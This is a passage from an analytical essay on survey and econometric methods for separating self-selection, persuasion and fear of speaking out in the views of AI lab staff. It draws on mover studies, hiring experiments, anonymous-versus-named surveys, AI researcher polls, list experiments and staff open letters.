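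At a lab, the equivalent of a semester of economics would be access to unreleased models and internal test results. Suppose the security team gets a new model in March and everyone else gets it in June. Outside researchers could survey the same people in February and May to see whether the security team's forecasts changed more than other people's. Comparing each person's two forecasts would remove differences in who works on which team, as it did in Zurich, and both groups would have seen the same public news. But colleagues talk, so some of the evidence would reach other teams before the May survey, and the comparison would understate its effect.

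### Following people who change employer

Labour economists faced a similar puzzle about pay. Some firms pay much more than others, either because they employ people who would earn a lot anywhere or because they pay the same person more. John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis developed a method in the 1990s that splits each person's wage into parts. Applied to opinions, it would look like this:

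Answer = person part + lab part + year part + noise

The person part is what someone carries from job to job, and the lab part is what a lab adds to the answer of anyone who works there. The year part covers changes that affect everyone, such as the public release of a startling new model. Only people who change labs make it possible to separate the person part from the lab part, because everyone else appears at only one lab.

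Suppose staff at lab A give an average 80% chance that AI will do most of their company's research within five years, and staff at lab B give 50%. Compared with colleagues who stay, people who move from B to A raise their forecasts by 6 points, and people who move from A to B lower theirs by 6. The labs would then account for about 6 points of the 30-point gap. The other 24 would come from differences between the people who work there, so self-selection would explain most of the gap.

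The method assumes that people don't move because their views have just changed. That may be reasonable for an accountant who follows her husband to another city, but it is a poor assumption for Coxon, the researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. If his worries had been growing for a year before he moved, the calculation would attribute to Anthropic the last part of a change that began at OpenAI. Researchers can check for this in the surveys movers answered before they left. If their answers were already drifting towards the new employer's view, the estimate of the lab part is too large.

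Workers lose a firm's high pay when they leave, but they can keep beliefs they formed there. An engineer who has read a worrying test report at lab A still knows what it contained when he gets to lab B. So persuasion should change people's beliefs when they join a lab but have little effect when they leave, while the effect of social influence should fade once they have new colleagues. Chilling should change named answers both when people join and when they leave, but not anonymous answers. The ordinary version of the method assumes that joining and leaving have equal and opposite effects, so researchers would have to estimate them separately.

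That would require a lot of data, and there may not be much. If ten researchers moved from B to A, and each person's forecast typically varied by 20 points from one survey to the next by chance, the average change among the ten would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, twice the size of the effect in the example. With few movers, the method also tends to exaggerate how much employers differ, because chance variation among the movers looks like a difference between employers.

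Studying people who move between labs can show only how the labs differ. If every leading lab made its staff equally sure that AI is advancing fast, someone moving from one to another wouldn't change her mind, and the estimated effect would be the same for each lab. To find an effect that all labs share, researchers would need to study people who move between labs and universities, government or ordinary software companies. Such people may be unusual, especially those who give up a lab salary to leave.

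### Which side does the choosing: Brazilian companies

Selection can happen because applicants choose employers, because employers choose applicants, or both. In *Politics at Work*, Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso (2025) studied this in Brazil using data on the party affiliations of business owners and private-sector workers, and found that owners were considerably more likely to employ members of their own party. In a 2022 draft covering 2002 to 2019, political matching was stronger than matching by gender or race, and it grew while the other two declined.

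Part of the pattern arose because political and social networks overlap, so an owner may hire a friend of a friend who happens to share his party. To find out whether politics itself mattered, the economists had owners evaluate invented résumés that contained political signals. Other things being equal, owners preferred workers from their own party, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's research summary, *Politics at Work*. Because the candidates were invented, the owners couldn't have influenced their politics, and the candidates couldn't have chosen the owners. An earlier version of the research, by Teso, Colonnelli and Pinho Neto, found that owners' preferences for workers of their own party contributed more to the matching than workers' preferences for like-minded colleagues did.

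Whether applicants or employers do the selecting affects which remedy would work. Blind assessment of applications might bring in a wider range of views if labs mostly turn down sceptics who apply, but it would change nothing if sceptics never apply. Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model includes both applicants' and employers' choices. Because American research on the model found only weak evidence for attraction, the Brazilian results make employers' choices worth examining first.

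An outsider could send AI labs pairs of matching applications, one listing volunteer work for a group that wants to pause AI development and the other listing similar work for a neutral charity. This is harder with a handful of labs than with a whole country's business owners. Recruiters would soon notice a run of strange applications, and labs may fill many research jobs through personal contacts.

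A similar study of AI labs would also be harder to interpret. Party membership has little to do with being a good warehouse manager, and in Brazil workers who shared their owner's party were paid more and promoted faster although they were less qualified. A lab that rejects someone who thinks AI progress is about to stop may be rejecting him for dissenting, or it may reasonably believe that he misunderstands the technology. To tell these apart, researchers would need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on the interviewer's opinions about AI. In Brazil, firms where more workers shared the owner's party also grew less than comparable firms, but comparing the growth of three or four AI companies would show nothing reliable about the effects of their hiring.

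### Comparing anonymous and named answers: Californian students

Every method so far has relied on the assumption that people say what they think. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2024) tested that assumption by asking students at American colleges about sensitive social and political issues. He randomly assigned them to a private or a public condition and compared their answers.

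According to the plan that Braghieri registered for the first experiment, all the students first said how much of $100 they would share with Athlete Ally, a group that campaigns for gay and transgender people in sport, if a draw selected them. The researchers promised to carry out the decision automatically. The students learned which condition they were in only after that. The private group was told that its answers would remain anonymous, and the public group got hints that theirs would not. In a follow-up that Braghieri (2023) registered as *PC 3*, the private group read that about 200 other students would see only combined results and that not even the research team would match answers to individuals.

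Students gave different answers in public and in private. Their public statements were 30 to 50% less informative, according to Orlando in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university.

A statement is informative to the extent that it helps a listener work out what the speaker privately thinks. Public pressure does little harm to this if it shifts everyone's statements by the same amount. If every employee rated a lab's safety record one point higher under their own name, a reader could subtract the point. But if Joan adds four points and a colleague adds none, a reader can't tell a satisfied employee from a frightened one. In the model, *c* is the share of remaining dissenters who hide their views, but it doesn't show which employees they are.

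When a survey randomly assigns people to answer by name or anonymously, the difference between the two groups' answers can't come from who chose to speak up. Named critics and anonymous sources in the press are different people, so comparing them mixes the effect of people holding back when named with the decision to talk to a reporter. A single survey could also find gaps in opposite directions, with staff at a lab expressing less fear of AI but more praise for their employer when they answer by name.

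Joan said nothing at the staff meeting, and an experiment that collects an answer from everyone doesn't capture that. Morales and Samahita distinguish people who express a view they don't hold from people who prefer not to express any view. A survey at a lab would need to let people decline to answer, and researchers would need to count how many more people declined in the public condition.

Anonymity is the hardest part to reproduce. A student can believe that a professor won't look up his answers, and he risks some embarrassment if he is wrong. A lab employee may be answering on a company laptop, about a team of eight people, with a large amount of unvested stock at stake. An outside body would have to run the survey on personal devices and publish no results for small groups. For the public condition, researchers couldn't decently make a random half of the staff risk their jobs, but they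 could use milder versions, such as telling people that their immediate teammates will see their answers. That would underestimate the chilling effect of real exposure to management.

Social scientists often attach payments to answers so that people take them seriously. A smaller difficulty is that a chance of deciding where $100 goes may mean much less to a well-paid AI researcher than to a student.

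### Correcting false beliefs about other people: Saudi husbands

Kuran's theory of hidden opinions implies that people will act differently if they discover how many others secretly agree with them. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found this in Saudi Arabia. Women needed approval from a male guardian, usually a husband or father, to take a job, and fewer than 15% of women over 15 were in the labour force in 2017, according to J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*.

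The sample was 500 married men. The vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed, even among their own neighbours. This is a weaker form of pluralistic ignorance, because the men did not necessarily think that most others disagreed with them.

Bursztyn and colleagues then told a randomly chosen group of the men the true level of support. These men became more willing to sign up for a service that would match their wives with jobs. Signing up was costly, so it was better evidence than another survey answer. Four months later, the wives of the men who had received the correct figures were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home, although neither the law nor the men's household finances had changed. In a separate experiment with a local company, telling women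 the true level of support also affected which job they chose.

*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* later asked male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh two of the same questions and four new ones. It largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women's work, but answers to three of the new questions, including ones about the effects on the family, followed a very different pattern. People can be wrong about what others think on one question and roughly right on a closely related one. A lab survey that asked only whether "the company takes safety seriously" might therefore miss that staff misjudge their colleagues' views on a narrower question, such as whether the last model was released too early.

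Running this study at a lab would require two anonymous questions, one about the employee's own view and one about the share of colleagues who hold it. If 60% of staff thought the last release was premature but the typical guess was 20%, that would be pluralistic ignorance. Researchers could then tell some staff the true figure and see whether more of them raised concerns through official channels.

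In a company of a few thousand people who share offices and chat channels, the figure would spread within a day, leaving no uninformed group to compare with. It would be easier to tell whole offices at different times, or several labs in a random order, but with so few labs a single unrelated scandal could spoil the comparison.

The husbands also had less to fear from any one person. Their response suggests they had held back largely because they imagined that other men disapproved, and accurate numbers could correct that. Joan would still worry about her manager and her shares after seeing such numbers, so a poll that changed nobody's behaviour would not rule out chilling.

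The biggest difference is what people learn from the figure. When a Saudi husband learns that his neighbours approve of working wives, he mostly learns how they would react to him. When an engineer learns that 60% of her colleagues put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%, she also learns something about the chance of a catastrophe, because some of those colleagues may have evidence that she lacks. If she then signs an internal letter, she may have lost her fear of standing out or changed her mind. Researchers could tell which by asking the anonymous question again. If her private answer is the same and only her public behaviour has changed, she had been holding back. If her private answer has moved towards her colleagues', the poll has influenced her, and the next poll will find more agreement than the first did.

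## Surveys of AI researchers and lab staff

Researchers designed the studies of soldiers, students and Saudi husbands to separate one cause of agreement from another. Most surveys about AI were instead meant to collect forecasts or opinions from the whole field, and lab staff are a small and often uncounted share of the respondents. Few surveys are aimed at lab staff, and it is hard to know who answered those.

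### What AI researchers in general believe

Since 2016, the research organisation AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents to its fourth survey answered in December 2024, and it released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at one of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

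The survey's respondents gave an average chance of 18%, and a median of 10%, that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When AI Impacts combined answers to three wordings of this question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median respondent put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042.

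These figures provide a base rate. Suppose a reporter finds that 90% of a lab's staff put the risk at 10% or more. If the lab had hired at random from published researchers, about half of its staff would have held that view when they joined, so self-selection, persuasion and chilling only need to explain the difference.

The wider field's forecasts also change over time. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT had made recent progress widely visible. Some of that shift may reflect who answered, because AI Impacts recruited from more conferences in 2023. But if most of it is real, researchers with no access to a lab's secrets changed their forecasts by about a decade in a year. Someone who surveyed only lab staff in those years might have attributed the same change to inside information.

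AI Impacts can't provide the lab-staff half of the comparison. Its researchers think that staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented in the sample, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it was drawn. Portfolio gives results for all respondents together, with no separate figure for lab staff.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

Nine out of ten people AI Impacts contacted for the latest round didn't reply, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% of respondents who gave that answer would correspond to only 34% of the people invited.

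It would be surprising if worried researchers had replied at twice the normal rate. AI Impacts calls its project a survey on progress in AI, so the invitation gave them no obvious reason to. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked the 2023 round for this kind of problem and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That round offered rewards and had a response rate of 15%. But such a check can't compare opinions, because researchers don't know the opinions of the people who didn't answer.

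The bias could also be in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers who think the approach has reached a dead end may have moved to another subject and stopped publishing at AI conferences.

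Who takes part can greatly affect a survey's results. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University polled the audience on AI risk with a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in that survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people with strong fears are more likely to attend an event about AI risk. Other causes include slightly different wording, a different way of recording answers and more than two years of AI progress between the two surveys.

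A survey at a lab would face the same problem on a smaller scale. If 300 of 1,000 employees answered and 240 of them agreed with the company, agreement among the whole staff could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on the views of the 700 who did not answer. Employees may ignore the survey because they disagree and are afraid to say so, or because they agree and are busy.

### The wording of the question

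AI Impacts asks about the same topic in several ways and reports all the results because earlier rounds had shown that answers depend on the wording, according to its *FAQ*. In the latest round, researchers who were asked when every occupation could be automated gave a median date of 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile.

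Critics have also objected to the questions about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other backers who had supported campaigns on the existential risks of AI, and that some researchers suspect this funding influenced the framing of the questions.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) objected more broadly, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities conceals how uncertain and varied their views are. In their own survey, run in June and July 2024, they asked respondents, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation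 (9%).

The 3% and the 51% are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century and still worry most about fraud and fake news, which are already happening. The AI Impacts question raises extinction with people who may rarely think about it, while the open question misses everyone who ranks it as their second-biggest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues' approach is better for finding out what researchers care about, and AI Impacts' is better for comparing how likely different groups think an outcome is.

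Comparing lab staff with other researchers requires asking both groups the same question at about the same time. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave 10%, but to a question that had no deadline and counted humanity's permanent loss of power as well as extinction. Hubinger's claim is much stronger, even though the numbers are similar.

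### Comparisons between employers

O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers at universities, companies and public bodies. They invited 99,516 people with papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those invited, 5,318 (5.3%) finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260. About 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so fewer than 1,000 worked in companies or government.

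Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4%), and hardly any of them named damage to the environment. The two groups gave similar answers to some other questions. For example, 43% of company researchers and 47% of university researchers thought AI companies should have to get explicit permission from creators before training on their work.

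"Industry" here includes every company whose staff publish AI research, from carmakers to start-ups, and OpenAI and Anthropic could employ only a small fraction of these researchers. The finding about hype shows how misleading the category may be. If lab staff were exaggerating AI to advertise it, they would be unlikely to complain about hype. But a researcher at an ordinary software company might well complain, because she has to explain to her boss what AI can't do.

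O'Donovan and colleagues began with a theory from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. They concluded that their results supported it, but they mainly compared researchers with the British public and did not compare people who build the most advanced models with people who read about them. If the theory applied to labs, staff should disagree with each other more than outside enthusiasts do, which would make insider agreement harder to explain.

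For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people with papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied (10%). They included 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 AI safety researchers. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated received an average rating of 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers.

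Only 18 respondents worked in industry, so the gap of 0.3 between them and the academics has a margin of error of about 0.6 either way and could easily be due to chance. The gap between the industry respondents and the safety researchers is much too large to be due to chance. However, most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, and people who think the risks are overstated rarely apply for such a fellowship. Field did not report answers by named employer, so his survey can't show how staff at any particular lab compare with the rest.

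Schuett and colleagues (2023) compared lab staff with other experts in a survey published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. They sent 50 statements about what AGI labs should do to 92 experts at labs, universities and civil society organisations, and 51 (55%) replied. They defined AGI labs as organisations that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and also included companies such as Microsoft and Meta that do similar research. Agreement with the statements was high in every group. It was somewhat higher on average among lab staff, but the groups did not differ significantly on any single statement.

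This survey is an early example of lab staff agreeing with outside experts, but it provides little evidence about the conduct claim. An employee can agree that labs should test models for dangerous abilities without criticising anyone. A harder question would have been whether her own employer had tested its last model well enough. Schuett and colleagues also chose whom to invite, so the lab staff they invited were probably already interested in how companies should be governed.

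| Survey | Invited | Response | Employers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 19,874 | 10%; 1,580 analysed | None in the summary figures |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 99,516 | 7.6% started; 4,260 analysed | Universities, companies, public bodies |
| Field, 2025 | 1,090 | 10%; 111 replies | Academics, industry, safety researchers |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 92 | 55%; 51 replies | Labs, academia, civil society |

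A standing panel could provide better evidence, because its members answer repeatedly and their forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2030 for experts, 2037 for the public and 2028 for superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). The expert median isn't broken down by employer, so it groups any lab employees on the panel with the professors.

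The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, so people can expect fast progress without having a career in AI. Experts also disagree widely among themselves. In 2025, the same panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. If lab staff gave answers much closer together than that, their agreement would need an explanation.

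The institute could apply the forecasting test described earlier by recording which panel members work at labs and scoring their forecasts separately. The panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 can be checked once the year is over.

### Why one survey can't separate selection from persuasion

Suppose O'Donovan and colleagues had found that 60% of lab staff and 40% of academics thought the public worried too much. As with the surveys of serving soldiers, the gap could come from who joined, who left or what happened to people at work, and the percentages alone would not show which.

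Only 21% of the respondents to Field's survey had much knowledge of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as preserving themselves. The respondents who worried least about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Field suggested that explaining the concepts clearly would be a good start for communicating about safety. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so their worry may explain why they know these ideas.

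Asking staff how long they have worked at a lab doesn't show whether they were persuaded there or already agreed when they joined, because the lab may have hired different kinds of people in different years. Asking them what they thought before they joined is unreliable too, because people tend to remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were.

Field's survey also included a stronger design, a randomized experiment. A computer assigned each participant at random to one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading. Because the assignment was random, a larger shift in one group would be due to its text.

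A lab could copy this by showing an internal test report to a random half of its new staff in their first week and to the other half in their third month, and asking everyone for a forecast in between. That would measure how much one piece of evidence persuades people, but it would miss any change caused by years of working with colleagues.

### Anonymous surveys of lab staff

Staff who speak under their own names are unusual. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade says the sample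 isn't representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, safety teams are over-represented, and most of those who agreed to take part had something to say. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an independent nonprofit that campaigns for better legal protection of AI employees, developed a survey to reach people who would never appear on camera. It worked with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the survey. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may answer. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes ten. It asks whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist for reporting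 them.

Every question is optional, including the employer's name, and AIWI says it doesn't record IP addresses. It advises people to answer on a personal device and a private network. It also tells them that it won't compare or rank companies, so they can't help or hurt their employer by misrepresenting it.

AIWI has to check that respondents work at a lab without learning who they are, and it describes four methods:

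- It distributes the survey through particular recruitment routes, which give a first indication of who is likely to be answering.
- It monitors how people complete the survey and looks for inconsistent navigation.
- It asks trivial questions that only someone working inside one of these organisations should be able to answer.
- After the survey closes, it removes answers that contradict each other in ways that suggest bad faith.

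These checks would stop a bored stranger or a simple bot. They probably wouldn't stop a former employee, a contractor or a current employee's husband, any of whom may know the answers to trivial questions about the company. Organisers of open letters have the same problem with anonymous signatures.

Stricter checks would make some respondents trust AIWI less. A work email address would prove where someone works, but it would also reveal who they are. Even answers to harmless questions can identify someone when combined. Suppose a lab has 60 people testing its models for dangerous abilities, four of them joined before 2023, and only one of those four works in London. Her team, start date and location are enough to identify her. Employees can protect themselves by skipping such questions, but then AIWI can't tell whether its respondents are mostly researchers or mostly salespeople.

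AIWI's page may also reduce trust in the survey, because it promises "no metadata collection" and then lists monitoring survey-completion metadata as one of its checks. The two statements may be compatible if AIWI records only how long someone spent on each page, but a nervous employee who reads both may decide not to answer. The survey will understate how much fear keeps staff quiet if the most frightened people stay away, and overstate it if people with a grievance are the most eager to take part. The answers alone can't show which effect is larger.

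AIWI said that it would publish a report and use the findings to guide its work. It campaigns for employee protection, so it would benefit from finding that staff face serious barriers, but a university ethics board and a fixed questionnaire limit how far that interest could influence the results. The survey asks about raising concerns, not about how fast or dangerous staff think AI is, so the answers would be direct evidence about chilling but would not provide the private agreement figure in the three-number model.

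### Movchan Agency's figure of 82%

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing shares.

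The question covers silence about both serious and minor concerns. The 82% would include an engineer who thought a model could help someone build a weapon and said nothing, as well as a colleague who noticed that a sales presentation overstated a chatbot's accuracy by two points and let it pass. Neither the 82% nor the 54% shows how many people kept quiet about safety. Of those who had kept quiet, 42% gave blacklisting as a reason, which is about a third of all respondents (42% of 82%).

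Without a similar figure for other workers, the 82% also can't show that AI companies are worse. Many people in banks and hospitals have probably kept quiet in at least one meeting because speaking seemed unwise.

"AI workers" is a loose label that could cover people who train frontier models as well as people at the thousands of companies that build products with those models. Someone at a twenty-person start-up may fear her boss for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. The results also depend on how the agency found its respondents and checked their jobs. Commercial survey panels pay members for each questionnaire they complete, so some members will claim whatever job the first question asks for. If they guess that the survey is about frightened employees, they may well say that they are frightened.

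Mousicos reported that many respondents would leave for a company with a more honest public position, and that nearly one in four thought their company's claims about AI were overstated. Striking numbers bring a marketing agency attention whether or not they are accurate. These may also bring it business, because they give AI companies a reason to improve how they present themselves to the public, which is the kind of work a marketing agency sells. The findings may still be true, but the agency had no commercial reason to look hard for errors that inflated them.

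Another result in the survey gives a rough check on its sample. Mousicos reported that 72% of respondents would support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities. In a Cybernews poll held between 1 and 9 October 2026, nearly 40% of 103 researchers who had published on AI said that development of the most advanced systems should be slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A pause is more drastic than a slowdown, so one might expect it to have less support. Although the wording and the respondents differ, and a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about 10 points, the gap is large enough to suggest that Movchan's respondents were unusually critical of their industry, or that the survey's questions encouraged criticism.

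The 82% figure is weak evidence that most frontier lab staff conceal safety concerns. It is better evidence that some people in the wider industry fear being blacklisted and losing shares, the same kinds of fear that kept Joan quiet. A lab could find out how common those fears are among its own staff with a survey that asks only about safety and covers a definite period, such as the past six months.

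### Companies' polls of their own staff

A lab that surveys its own staff doesn't need to verify where they work. Anthropic has polled its staff for its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and risks. One question was whether a model could replace a junior researcher, which bears on how close AI is to doing AI research by itself. Respondents have used the model at work for weeks, so their opinions draw on evidence that outsiders lack.

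But the employer is asking its own employees, and it isn't clear which answer they might think the company wants. A yes makes the model sound impressive to customers, but it could also oblige the company to treat the model as more dangerous and delay its release. Staff may therefore feel pressure in either direction, depending on whether their managers are more worried about rivals or about safeguards.

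Survey results are harder to interpret if a company follows up with some respondents and they change their answers. In an invented example, a lab asks 20 employees whether its new model could replace a junior researcher. Four say yes and 16 say no. The lab contacts the four to make sure they understood the question. It explains that replacing someone means doing the whole job for months, including noticing when an experiment is pointless, not just writing good code when asked. All four change their answer to no.

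The four may have been persuaded, and for good reason. They had been thinking about individual tasks, the explanation drew their attention to the rest of the job, and their second answer is better than their first. But they have also learned that their first answer was unwelcome enough for somebody to follow it up, and that the person asking knows their names. An employee who still thinks the answer is yes may say no to avoid an argument, and the company would record the same answer as if they had been persuaded.

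Contacting only the people who said yes also biases the result, even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose a quarter of those who said yes and a quarter of those who said no had misunderstood the question. If the lab checks with only the four who said yes, one changes to no and the total falls to three. If it checks with all 20, one yes becomes a no and four noes become yeses, so the total rises to seven.

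A lab could separate clarification from pressure by giving the improved question to a new group of employees who hadn't answered the original. If 5% of the old group say yes after the follow-up and 5% of the new group also say yes, the explanation probably changed people's minds. If 20% of the new group say yes instead, the follow-up probably pushed the old group towards no. With 20 people in each group, the difference between 5% and 20% is three people, so the lab would have to poll several hundred. Staff would also need to send their answers to an outside body that doesn't pass on names.

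### The list experiment

An outside body still has to convince staff that it won't reveal their answers. A *list experiment* reduces the need for trust. Respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones, so nobody can work out what a particular person thinks even by reading all the data.

At a lab with 1,000 staff, it would work like this. The researchers divide the staff at random into two groups of 500. They give the first group four statements that nobody would be afraid to answer:

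- I have worked for more than two companies.
- I would rather work at home than in the office.
- I use our models in my spare time.
- I have run a marathon this year.

The other group gets the same four statements and a sensitive fifth one, such as "My employer released its last model before testing it properly." If Joan agrees with that and with two of the others, she reports only the number three. Her manager can't tell whether the sensitive statement is one of them.

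Because staff received the lists at random, the two groups should agree with the four harmless statements equally often. Any difference in the average count comes from the fifth statement. If the average is 1.90 in the group with four statements and 2.25 in the group with five, the difference is 0.35, so about 35% of staff think the company released the model too early.

The method has two weak points. It works only if the sensitive statement doesn't change how people count the others, but a startled employee may report a lower number to be safe. It also fails to protect someone who agrees with all five statements, because her count reveals her answer to the sensitive one. One of the harmless statements should therefore be something hardly anyone can claim, like having run a marathon.

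The main cost is precision. The counts vary from person to person for reasons unrelated to the sensitive statement, such as how many people like working at home, and this variation hides the difference the researchers are looking for. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is:

√(1²/500 + 1²/500) ≈ 0.063

The list experiment's standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 12 points, and the estimate of 35% is compatible with anything from 23% to 47%. If the researchers asked all 1,000 employees the sensitive question directly, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. A list experiment would need about 17,500 people to be as precise, which is several times the staff of many labs.

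A list experiment is less precise than a direct question, so it is worth using only if direct answers are very misleading. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) combined three decades of list experiments and compared them with direct questions. The bias from people hiding their views was typically smaller than 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some topics. A list experiment with 1,000 respondents would usually be too imprecise to detect a bias of that size. If fear shifts direct answers by less than about 6 points, the direct question will on average come closer to the truth.

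Lab staff may be more fearful than the people in those studies, though, because they risk losing their jobs and a lot of money, not only embarrassment. In the silence lab described earlier, 90% of staff said in named answers that they agreed with a claim, but only 50% believed it. A list experiment would easily detect that 40-point gap, but it probably wouldn't detect the 10-point gap in the mixture lab.

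Researchers can make the estimate more precise by choosing harmless statements so that people who agree with one usually disagree with another, which makes the counts vary less. Reducing the standard deviation from 1 to 0.7 would lower the standard error from 6.3 points to about 4.4. Researchers could also give both groups two lists, adding the sensitive statement to one list for the first group and to the other list for the second. Each group then acts as the comparison for the other, which lowers the standard error from 6.3 points to about 4.5 if the counts on the two lists are unrelated.

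These figures assume that everyone answers. If only 300 of the 1,000 employees do, the standard error with a single list rises to between 11 and 12 points, and the 700 who did not answer may still be the ones with the most reason to hide their views.

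## Open letters signed by lab employees

The organisers of an open letter usually publish the signatories' names along with the count, whereas a list experiment gives a total and hides each person's answer. Signatories aren't a random sample, so a letter can't show what the average employee thinks. It does record how many people at a lab would state a view where their managers could see it, which makes it a partial measure of public agreement, the *S* of the three-number model.

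The number of signatures on a letter is hard to interpret without knowing what the letter demanded, how many people could have signed, how many withheld their names, and whether management supported or opposed it. The table gives these details for four letters.

| Letter | Demand | Signers | People who could have signed | Anonymous | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | Bring back Sam Altman | Over 700 | About 770 | Staff signed by name | Board against, executives for |
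| Right to warn, June 2024 | Let staff criticise labs over risks | 13 | All current and former lab staff | 6 (46%) | The demands were aimed at it |
| We Will Not Be Divided, February 2026 | Refuse two military uses of AI | Over 450 in the first days, later nearly 900 | Nearly 200,000 at Alphabet, under 10,000 at OpenAI | About half | OpenAI's chief executive agreed; Google's position was open |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Build tools that could slow AI | 1,134 on the first day | About 26,000 at the three main labs | 267 (24%) | Anthropic and OpenAI for, Google noncommittal |

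### OpenAI staff and Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Within days, over 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying that they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. He returned in less than a week.

More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter supporting Altman, far more than signed any of the later letters. Some employees afterwards told reporters that colleagues had pressed them to sign. Staff also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt while Altman was out. Other employees replied that their support was sincere and that the directors had never properly explained Altman's dismissal.

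These accounts are compatible. An engineer who wanted Altman back so that she could sell her shares really wanted him back, but her signature is no evidence that she thought he was handling the risks of AI well. A colleague who signed only because his whole team had signed was falsifying his preference. A third may have been angry with the board and not thought about the shares or the team.

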